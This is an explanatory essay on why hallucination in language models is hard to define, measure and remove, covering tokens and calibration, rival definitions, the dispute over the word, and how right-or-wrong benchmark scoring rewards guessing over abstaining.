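# Why hallucination in language models is hard to define, measure and remove by editing weights

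## How a language model produces and stores factual statements

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call such an output a hallucination. The term has several competing definitions, and a working one is a plausible statement by a model that is false by the standard the task sets.

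On 11 May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the app of DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model with about 600 billion parameters: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three separate attempts, the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. "I don't know" would have been an acceptable answer, since the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. The test is reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), of which Kalai is the first author.

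The same team asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007); the dissertation dates from 2001. A handful of replies about one man is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, and models have changed a great deal since May 2025. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the group's revised account published in *Nature* a year later, still described confident falsehoods as a problem of state-of-the-art systems.

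### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is often one token, and a rare word takes several. The name DEEPSEEK splits into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives EEP as one unit rather than as three letters it could count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the name letter by letter and reached the right answer, one.

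The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw that favors likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, asking the same question three times can produce three different dates. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

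Nothing in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. Suppose a model has learned how sentences about birthdays go but has no information about one particular person. After the words "Her birthday is", it puts nearly all its probability on dates. If it spreads that probability evenly over 365 days, the true date and each of the 364 false ones get about 0.27%. Every date makes an equally grammatical sentence, and a random draw produces a false one 364 times in 365. A real model will favour some dates over others, but unless something in its training text points to the right one, the favoured dates are no more likely to be correct.

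### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with a network whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are random, and runs it on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50% and 4.61 for one given 1%.

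Developers track the average penalty, or log-perplexity, on text they have kept out of training. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports averages, all measured on OpenAI's own code, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithms are natural, the model's typical probability for the next token (a geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. The essay also notes that the average penalty should never reach zero, because no model could predict the text with complete certainty, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

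A lower loss means that the model predicts text better. This often goes together with telling true sentences from false ones, since much text is accurate, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper, points out that the training text has no labels for true and false statements. The model trains only on examples of text that people wrote. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that recur millions of times, and large models rarely get them wrong. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can get it right only if the date appeared in the training text. Whether this makes errors mathematically unavoidable is disputed.

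Pretraining produces a base model. A base model may answer a question, or it may continue with more questions, as a page of exam exercises would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good replies. They then commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, people or an automatic checker score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Kalai and colleagues say post-training reduces some errors that base models copy from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays even though it had been through post-training.

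After training, a model's weights normally don't change while people use it. If a fact changes later, either the prompt has to include the new version, for example in a news report added by a search tool, or someone has to change the weights.

### Abstention and calibration

An abstention is a response, such as "I don't know", that declines to give an answer. Two models that answer similar shares of questions correctly can differ widely in how often they abstain and how often they are wrong. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini was right slightly more often, it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

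To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 90% each, it is calibrated on those answers if 90 are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only 60 are.

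A model can be calibrated without being accurate. The imaginary model that gave every date a probability of 0.27% is perfectly calibrated because it is right about once in 365 tries, as its probabilities imply, but almost every birthday it produces is false. With calibrated probabilities, a developer could avoid such errors by having the system withhold any answer whose probability falls below a chosen threshold.

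Several groups have measured how well calibrated real models are, and their results vary with the stage of training and the task. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports more generally that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple choice and that post-training damages calibration even where it improves accuracy. The paper attributes part of the damage to the chat format, citing evidence that assistant models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's.

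Results from mathematics fit this picture less well. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models of several families and sizes on mathematical reasoning problems and measured their expected calibration error. To compute this error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Every model the paper calls a base model had an error above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the overconfidence worse. In such work, "base" can mean the model before this reinforcement learning, which may already have had other training after pretraining.

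*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory that may explain part of the difference. In this theory, training on cross-entropy loss should make a model calibrated over the meanings of its answers, on questions like those in the training data, provided that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates the first token. A model can easily do this for "What is the capital of France?" but probably not for a problem that takes a page of working, since the answer depends on steps it has not yet produced. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it does not rule it out. It is therefore unsafe to read an assistant's probabilities as the chance that it is right unless somebody has checked them on the kind of question at hand.

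### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar units called blocks. For each token, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers often use in editing experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers and the stack has 48 blocks. A token's vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, and every block adds something to it.

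A block has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's vector. In the text "The chief scientist of OpenAI is", attention adds information from "chief scientist" and "OpenAI" to the vector at "is", which would otherwise contain information only about that word.

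The second part is the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network). For each token separately, it multiplies the token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each number in the product, multiplies by a second weight matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

A weight matrix is a table of numbers that maps one vector to another. For example, a matrix with the rows (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, −1) turns the vector (1, 2, 3) into (5, 3), because 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×3 = 5 and 0×1 + 3×2 − 1×3 = 3. Changing the last number in the first row from 1 to 2 changes this output to (8, 3), but it also changes the output for every other input whose third number is not zero. Editing a language model's weights to correct one fact causes the same problem on a much larger scale. In GPT-2 XL, each of the two matrices in a single MLP layer holds 1,600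 × 6,400 numbers, about 10.2 million, and the model uses both matrices to process text on every subject.

After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

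A model stores a fact in the sense that its weights together give a high probability to the right continuation of a text about the subject. No entry in these tables contains the phrase "chief scientist of OpenAI". How far researchers can trace one fact to particular layers is an empirical question. ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts in a trained model, change weights in MLP layers.

### A fact as a triple

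People who edit models write the fact they want to change as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The answer to "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" is the object that completes the triple (OpenAI, chief scientist, …).

Ilya Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's founding team, was its chief scientist for years. On 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that he was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, previously research director (Fortune, 2024), would replace him. Pachocki still held the post in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The correct triple therefore changed in May 2024 from (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) to (OpenAI, chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki).

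A model whose training text ends before that date will tend to answer "Ilya Sutskever" with high probability, because many articles named him as chief scientist. This error has a different cause from the false birthdays. DeepSeek-V3 apparently had no reliable record of Kalai's birthday and produced dates anyway, whereas the older model repeats a claim that its training text supported but that is no longer true. Abstaining would be a good remedy for the missing birthday. For the chief scientist, the natural remedy is to replace the old name with the new one. Model editing is designed to make such replacements by changing a trained model's answers about chosen facts without retraining it.

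Replacing one fact should change the answers to some related questions and leave others the same. After the edit, the model should answer that OpenAI's chief scientist took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, because Pachocki did. It should still name Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. It should also still name Sutskever as the chief scientist in 2023, but a crude edit could easily make the model get that wrong.

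### Defining, measuring and removing

Anyone who wants fewer hallucinations has to define, measure and remove them, and each task depends on the one before. The definition has to name a reference world, meaning whatever counts as the truth when judging an output: a source document, a database, or the real world at a given date. The answer "Ilya Sutskever" is correct if the reference is the world of 2023, false if it is the world of today, and correct again if it is an old press article pasted into the prompt.

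Researchers can count hallucinations only after settling that. A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers or claims divided by a stated total, so it depends on which total is used. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, but it attempted only 48% of them, so it was wrong on 54% of those it attempted. If an edited model answers "Jakub Pachocki" to the question that the engineer edited, the engineer has changed one answer. To show that the model hallucinates less, the engineer has to compare rates before and after the edit, using the same reference world and the same kind of total, on questions that include ones the edit was never meant to affect.

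## Deciding whether an answer counts as a hallucination

Suppose a prompt says "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) begins with this case because researchers would disagree about whether the reply is a hallucination. Those who work on summarization would say it is, since it contradicts the prompt, while those who work on open-domain question answering, where a model answers from general knowledge, would accept it, since Holmes is fictional.

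This ambiguity also affects published figures. If a company announces that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40%, it may have counted false statements about the world or summaries that contradict their source. A technique that reduces one kind of error may not reduce the other.

### How the word changed its meaning

Engineers working on language processing and image enhancement used the word "hallucination" as early as the 1980s, according to Undark's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's bullshitting* (2023). Liu and colleagues trace the present usage to a 2019 study of machine translation by Lee and colleagues, who looked for changes to an input sentence that made the translation lose its connection with the source. In this sense, translating a sentence about the weather as one about a football match would be a hallucination, and anyone who read both languages could spot it.

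Summarization researchers then broadened the term. Maynez and colleagues (2020) counted anything in a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) popularized a division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source, whether or not they are false. If an article reports that a company missed its sales target, a summary claiming that the company beat the target contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds the company's founding year, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one, even if the year is right.

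Chatbots usually answer without a source document. Researchers therefore broadened "source" to include databases and general knowledge, and "hallucination" came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. Later surveys revised their categories to reflect this change. Huang and colleagues, for example, separated failures of factuality, which they judged against real-world facts, from failures of faithfulness, which they judged against the instructions and context.

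The newest use of the term concerns agents, which act as well as write. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The page has "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, but the agent issues a command to click a nonexistent submit button. They count this as a hallucination because the command implies a false belief about the page. If the agent had represented the page correctly but wrongly chosen to click "Cancel", they would call that a planning error.

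The older meanings stayed in use alongside the new ones, and many researchers do not say which they intend. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 audit of natural language processing research by Venkit and colleagues. The audit found that the share of papers explicitly defining the term had fallen steadily since 2021, and that 40.46% of the researchers surveyed preferred the word "fabrication".

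Kim and colleagues then audited the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers often fail to make distinctions they consider important.

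### A definition that names its reference

Liu and colleagues argue that all these uses have the same structure and differ only in what they take as the truth. Their definition has five parts:

1. The reference world, W, formally consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which combinations are admissible. Besides a document or a database, it can be a web page or a chess program.
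2. The view function, V, picks out the part of W that is relevant to the input x and that the model is supposed to have access to.
3. The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two disagree.
4. The set C(y) contains the separate checkable claims that the output y expresses.
5. The truth function, T, takes the input and one claim and returns "true", "false" or "unknown", given W and P.

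The output hallucinates if and only if T returns "false" for at least one claim in C(y).

They apply this to a summary of an invented news article in which a company called TechCorp reports third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blames supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia for the shortfall, and the shares fall 8%. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeds expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praises the company's strong performance.

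The reference world is the set of facts in the article, the view is the whole article, and the conflict policy is that outside knowledge may not override it. The summary contains three claims. The claim that revenue was $2.1 billion is true. The claim that TechCorp exceeded expectations is false, because revenue was below the expected $2.3 billion. The claim that Smith praised a strong performance is also false, because in the article she explains a shortfall. A single false claim is enough to make a summary count as a hallucination, so a summary with one error in fifty claims would get the same verdict as this one. Measuring how bad a summary is also requires counting its claims and how many of them are false.

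An ordinary answer key is a special case in which the reference world never changes. The more general definition is useful when the truth depends on what happened earlier. In a text adventure, for example, "the agent can see the chest" may be true only if the agent picked up a lamp three moves before. The group's HalluWorld benchmark uses games and other artificial settings in which a program can compute the truth of every claim.

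The same answer can count as a hallucination under one conflict policy and as correct under another. The reply about Sherlock Holmes claims that he is fictional and that he has no real address. If the passage is the only authority, the first claim is unknown, because the passage does not mention whether Holmes is fictional. The second claim is false, because it contradicts the passage, so the reply is a hallucination. If facts about the real world override the passage, both claims are true and the reply is correct. The answer "221B Baker Street" passes under the first policy but fails under the second if it is taken as a claim about a real resident. On a hundred questions of this type, a model that always followed the passage would have a hallucination rate of 0% of answers under the first policy and 100% under the second.

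### Where the definition runs into trouble

The formal condition concerns only the claims in the output, but in explaining it, Liu and colleagues restrict hallucination to errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude cases where a model may represent its uncertainty internally but still answers confidently because of its training or a prompt.

Suppose two models both answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a prize that went to Jon Fosse. The first model has a firm but wrong association between Murakami and the prize. The second has internal signals that mark the answer as a guess, but its training rewarded confident answers. Both hallucinate under the formal condition, but only the first does under the explanation, and readers couldn't tell the models apart because their answers are identical. Liu and colleagues themselves write elsewhere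 in the paper that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. It seems better to keep the formal condition, drop the exclusion and treat the cause of an error as a separate question.

The cause still matters to anyone who wants to fix the error, and Kim and colleagues propose a way to investigate it without looking inside the model. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again with different wording, instructions and random sampling settings, adding no hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they conclude that it had access to the fact, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model gives a confident wrong answer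 to every version, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, they count the case as uncertainty, not hallucination.

They tried this on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from the trivia sets TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were uncertainty. When they added an instruction to the set inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell to 4% and uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the errors that had looked like stubborn false beliefs came from models that would say "I don't know" when a prompt invited that answer.

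The test can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge, because one right answer among all the versions is enough to show "access". A model guessing at random among five candidates has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). On the questions that Kim and colleagues classed as semantic illusions, the median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so luck could explain many of those right answers. The test also labels each question as a whole. If a model answers the original question with a confident falsehood but answers one rewording with "I don't know", the falsehood isn't counted as a hallucination.

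A second difficulty with Liu and colleagues' definition is how it treats "unknown" claims. If the TechCorp summary added that the company has 40,000 employees, that claim would be unknown, because the article gives no such figure. Under their definition, an unknown claim does not make an output a hallucination, but summarization researchers would call it a clear case of extrinsic hallucination. If a summary makes ten claims, of which the article supports seven, contradicts one and doesn't mention two, its hallucination rate is 10% of claims under Liu and colleagues' definition and 30% under the one used in summarization research.

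An evaluator could close this gap by adding a rule that anything missing from the article counts as false. The TechCorp example already relies on a similar but weaker assumption, that the article describes events completely. Otherwise, Smith might have praised the company in a sentence the reporter left out. But the stronger rule would also make a correct headcount "false" if the article didn't include it, which is an odd use of the word. Liu and colleagues present the earlier definitions as special cases of theirs, but for extrinsic hallucination, that holds only if the evaluator adds such a rule.

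They acknowledge other limits. Two evaluators may split the same answer into different claims. Open-domain questions have no complete reference world, so an evaluator has to choose a bounded and dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures agreement with that source, which may be wrong. When sources conflict, the choice of policy can be subjective, and they require evaluators to state which one they chose.

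They also answer researchers who see hallucination mainly as a problem of calibration, in which models guess when they should abstain. Their example is an agent whose internal picture of a web page omits one of the page's buttons. If the agent is well calibrated, it can report that it doesn't know how to complete the task, which avoids a false claim but leaves the task undone. This is a good argument against judging a system by its hallucination rate alone. It is a weaker objection to the calibration view, since by their own definition the agent is no longer hallucinating.

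### Rival definitions

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations more briefly, as "plausible falsehoods". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had earlier quoted Merriam-Webster's similar definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm." Kalai and colleagues divide the set of plausible strings into errors and valid strings, and they allow the errors to be any subset. This makes their results very general, but someone still has to decide which strings are errors. The word "plausible" excludes little except gibberish. Kim and colleagues object that current models are so fluent that almost everything they produce is plausible. They prefer to require confidence, meaning that the answer does not express uncertainty.

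*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input or the training data, whether or not it is true. The paper also redefines two older terms. An intrinsic hallucination now conflicts with the input or lacks support in it, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data.

Their examples show how far this departs from ordinary usage. If a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, the answer is outdated but not a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. If the prompt contains a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

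This definition has a practical advantage. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), crediting Augenstein and colleagues, explains that checking factuality requires an outside authority, whereas checking consistency requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. But outsiders rarely have the full training data of a commercial model. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the data included Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. They also accept a statement if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a web forum in that data does not count as hallucinating.

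Taken literally, their definition implies that correcting an outdated fact in a model can create a hallucination. Suppose an engineer edits an old model so that it names Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist instead of Ilya Sutskever. The new answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it conflicts with the text on which the model trained, whereas the old answer did not. To avoid this awkward result, one would have to count the engineer's correction as training data.

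In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination precisely enough to support a proof. They assume a computable function that gives the correct output for every input, and they call any inconsistency between the model and this function a hallucination. This definition is extremely broad. A wrong sum counts, and so does "I don't know", unless the function returns "I don't know" for that input. Many questions also have several good answers, which a function with one output per input cannot represent. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) therefore replaces the single correct output with a set of acceptable ones, and counts any output outside the set as a hallucination. The theorems' implications depend heavily on these definitions.

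The definitions give different verdicts on the same four answers:

| Answer | Plausible falsehood | Inconsistent with input or training data | Differs from the correct function | False against a stated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ilya Sutskever" today, from a model trained before May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, if the function describes today's world | Depends on the date of the reference |
| "Paris", when the document says Mars | No, as a statement about the world | Yes | Yes, if the function follows the document | Depends on the conflict policy |
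| A popular myth that the training text repeats | Yes | No | Yes, if the function describes the real world | Yes, if the reference is the real world |
| "I don't know" to a question about a birthday | No | No | Yes, unless the function abstains too | No |

The right definition of hallucination depends on its purpose. A newspaper that uses a chatbot to answer readers' questions needs to know how many answers are false today. A developer who wants to know whether the model invents things should not count answers that became false because the facts changed after training.

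### The dispute over the word

Some critics want to replace the word "hallucination". In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a matching external stimulus, and a language model that answers a question about a birthday perceives nothing. This objection appeared in Undark in 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar one to Mills and Angell, who call the term a misnomer.

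In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) focus on how speakers can use the ambiguity of "hallucination", which technically means an error in statistical text generation but in everyday use suggests a mind. One of their examples is the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans", which invites readers to imagine that people and models suffer from the same condition. If someone objects, the speaker can say they meant only the technical sense. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and add that a speaker can do it without meaning to deceive. They analyse examples and do not measure how many readers the word misleads.

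The most popular replacement among scientists, apart from "fabrication", is "confabulation". Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients, often with brain damage, give to fill gaps in memory without intending to deceive. The comparison fits DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays quite well, but less well where a model can give the right answer to a reworded question. For that reason Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for errors that survive every rewording. "Confabulation" also still compares the model to a human patient with a memory.

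Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject such comparisons altogether. They list "hallucinating" with "reasoning capabilities" and "intelligence" among the terms companies use to make their products seem human. In their view, a system does not make things up or even make mistakes, and language that makes it sound like an agent hides the people responsible for it. They recommend describing what people use a system for and what its inputs and outputs are. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists substitutes from a longer paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, including "errors" for "mistakes" and "output" for "answer".

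Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than terms such as "decision support systems". They cite no comparable finding for "hallucination". Liu and colleagues consider banning the word unrealistic because it is too well established. Replacing it with "false output" would remove the suggestion of perception and would probably help lay readers, but researchers would still have to state what the output is false about.

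### Hard cases

A model can have two different hallucination rates when facts change after its training data ends. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 12 wrong by today's facts, but nine of those 12 answers were correct when its training data ended. Its hallucination rate is 12% by today's facts and 3% by the facts at the cutoff. Users who want to know how often they will get a false answer need the 12% rate. A developer can use the 3% rate to see that teaching the model to stop inventing answers could remove at most three of the errors, since correcting the other nine requires newer information.

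Hedged claims are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true", and would judge a hedged statement only if it is falsifiable, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". But finding that X is false doesn't refute one such statement on its own. An evaluator would need many such statements, and would then be measuring calibration. Kim and colleagues exclude every answer that explicitly expresses uncertainty, including a wrong guess that begins "I am not sure but maybe". Under that rule, a developer could reduce a model's hallucination rate to zero by making it start every answer with those words, without correcting any of the answers. Anyone who excludes hedged answers should therefore report how many of them were wrong.

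In fiction, the same sentence can be an error or what the user wanted, depending on the request. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, as if it were on the American east coast. The system retrieves a document that identifies the country as fictional, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. Judged against the document, the capital is false and the population is unknown. If the user had asked for a short story set in Freedonia, both details would be acceptable inventions. A statement about an existing story, such as "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", is correct if the reference world is Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, and the user's request usually makes clear whether it is.

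Bang and colleagues do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contains evidence for it. A model could then take either side of a dispute, or different sides at different times, without hallucinating. Liu and colleagues' definition lets an evaluator mark a claim as unknown where the reference does not settle it, or choose a policy that favors one source and state that policy.

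People also disagree about whether a particular output is a hallucination even when they agree on the facts. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect hallucinations, found that hallucination is a matter of degree and that different speakers draw the line in different places. Even the best systems misclassified one item in six, and on the more ambiguous items the results were compatible with random guessing. Those systems are now more than two years old, but a better detector would not settle the disagreement among the people who label its data. If three of five annotators call a sentence a hallucination and the majority label is recorded, the two dissenting judgments are lost. Recording the share, 60%, keeps that information for anyone who later wants to use a different threshold.

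## Scoring models on short factual questions

Annotators disagree less when a question has one short answer. A grader (a person, a program or another model) compares each reply with an answer key and marks it as correct, wrong or an abstention. This gives three counts for each model, but calculating a hallucination rate still requires choosing which total to divide the wrong answers by.

Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 800 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 450 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 400.

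| Wrong answers divided by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 15% (150 of 1,000) | 15% (150 of 1,000) |
| Questions attempted | 15.8% (150 of 950) | 25% (150 of 600) |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75% (150 of 200) | 27.3% (150 of 550) |

The two models score the same when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions. A looks better when they are counted as a share of attempted questions, and B looks much better when they are counted as a share of the questions the model failed to get right. The share of all questions is the right measure for someone who wants to know how often a model will give them a false answer, while someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the share of attempted questions.

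The share of not-correct questions that a model answers wrongly describes what it does when it lacks the right answer. This share can rise even when the model improves. If A learned the answers to the 50 questions it had declined to answer, it would have 850 right and 150 wrong. Its rate would rise from 75% to 100%, although it made no new errors.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

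Many benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Suppose B's developer trains it to guess on the 400 questions where it used to abstain, and 10% of the guesses are right. B now answers 490 questions correctly and 510 incorrectly. Its accuracy has risen from 45% to 49%, which would count as an improvement on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, but its wrong answers have risen from 15% of all questions to 51%.

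A 10% success rate for guesses is realistic. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice. With no instructions about scoring, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right.

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score. They assume that each question has a finite list of plausible replies, where every reply scores 1 or 0, every abstention scores 0, and at least one other reply scores 1. Even when it is uncertain which reply is right, the replies' probabilities of being right must add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a probability above zero. That reply's expected score equals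 its probability of being right, which is higher than the zero for abstaining. For example, a birthday guessed at random has an expected score of 1/365.

The proof does not cover tests in which "I don't know" can be the right answer. One such test, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

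To find out how common right-or-wrong marking is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four leaderboards that were prominent in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests, and BIG-Bench Hard uses multiple choice or exact matching.
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH check whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to the key.
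- IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as avoiding commas.
- SWE-bench runs software tests on a model's repair to a program.
- Humanity's Last Exam marks answers to expert questions right or wrong.

The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An abstention might earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't replace a count of wrong answers, because a well-calibrated model can still be wrong almost every time.

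Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and at least one prominent ranking has since changed. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on a factual test and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate" on the same test. If that rate is 100% minus the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, B would earn 8.1 of the 15 points before it started guessing and 4.9 afterwards.

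### Confidence targets

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as India's JEE entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty so that a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above a confidence target, t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t).

To see why this works, suppose a model has an answer that is right with probability q. Its expected score for answering is

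q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t. Both sides contain −qt, so the condition reduces to q > t. The model gains by answering if its chance of being right exceeds the target and loses if that chance is lower.

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. For t = 0.75 the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3. The misprint would change some decisions about whether to answer. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%, so at 70% confidence the expected gain from answering is 0.1 points. With a penalty of 3, answering has an expected loss of 0.2 points.

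The three sets of answers from the example score as follows:

| Penalty (target) | A | B | B after guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 800 | 450 | 490 |
| 1 (50%) | 650 | 300 | −20 |
| 3 (75%) | 350 | 0 | −1,040 |
| 9 (90%) | −550 | −900 | −4,100 |

Guessing raises B's score only when wrong answers carry no penalty. At a penalty of 9, even A would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

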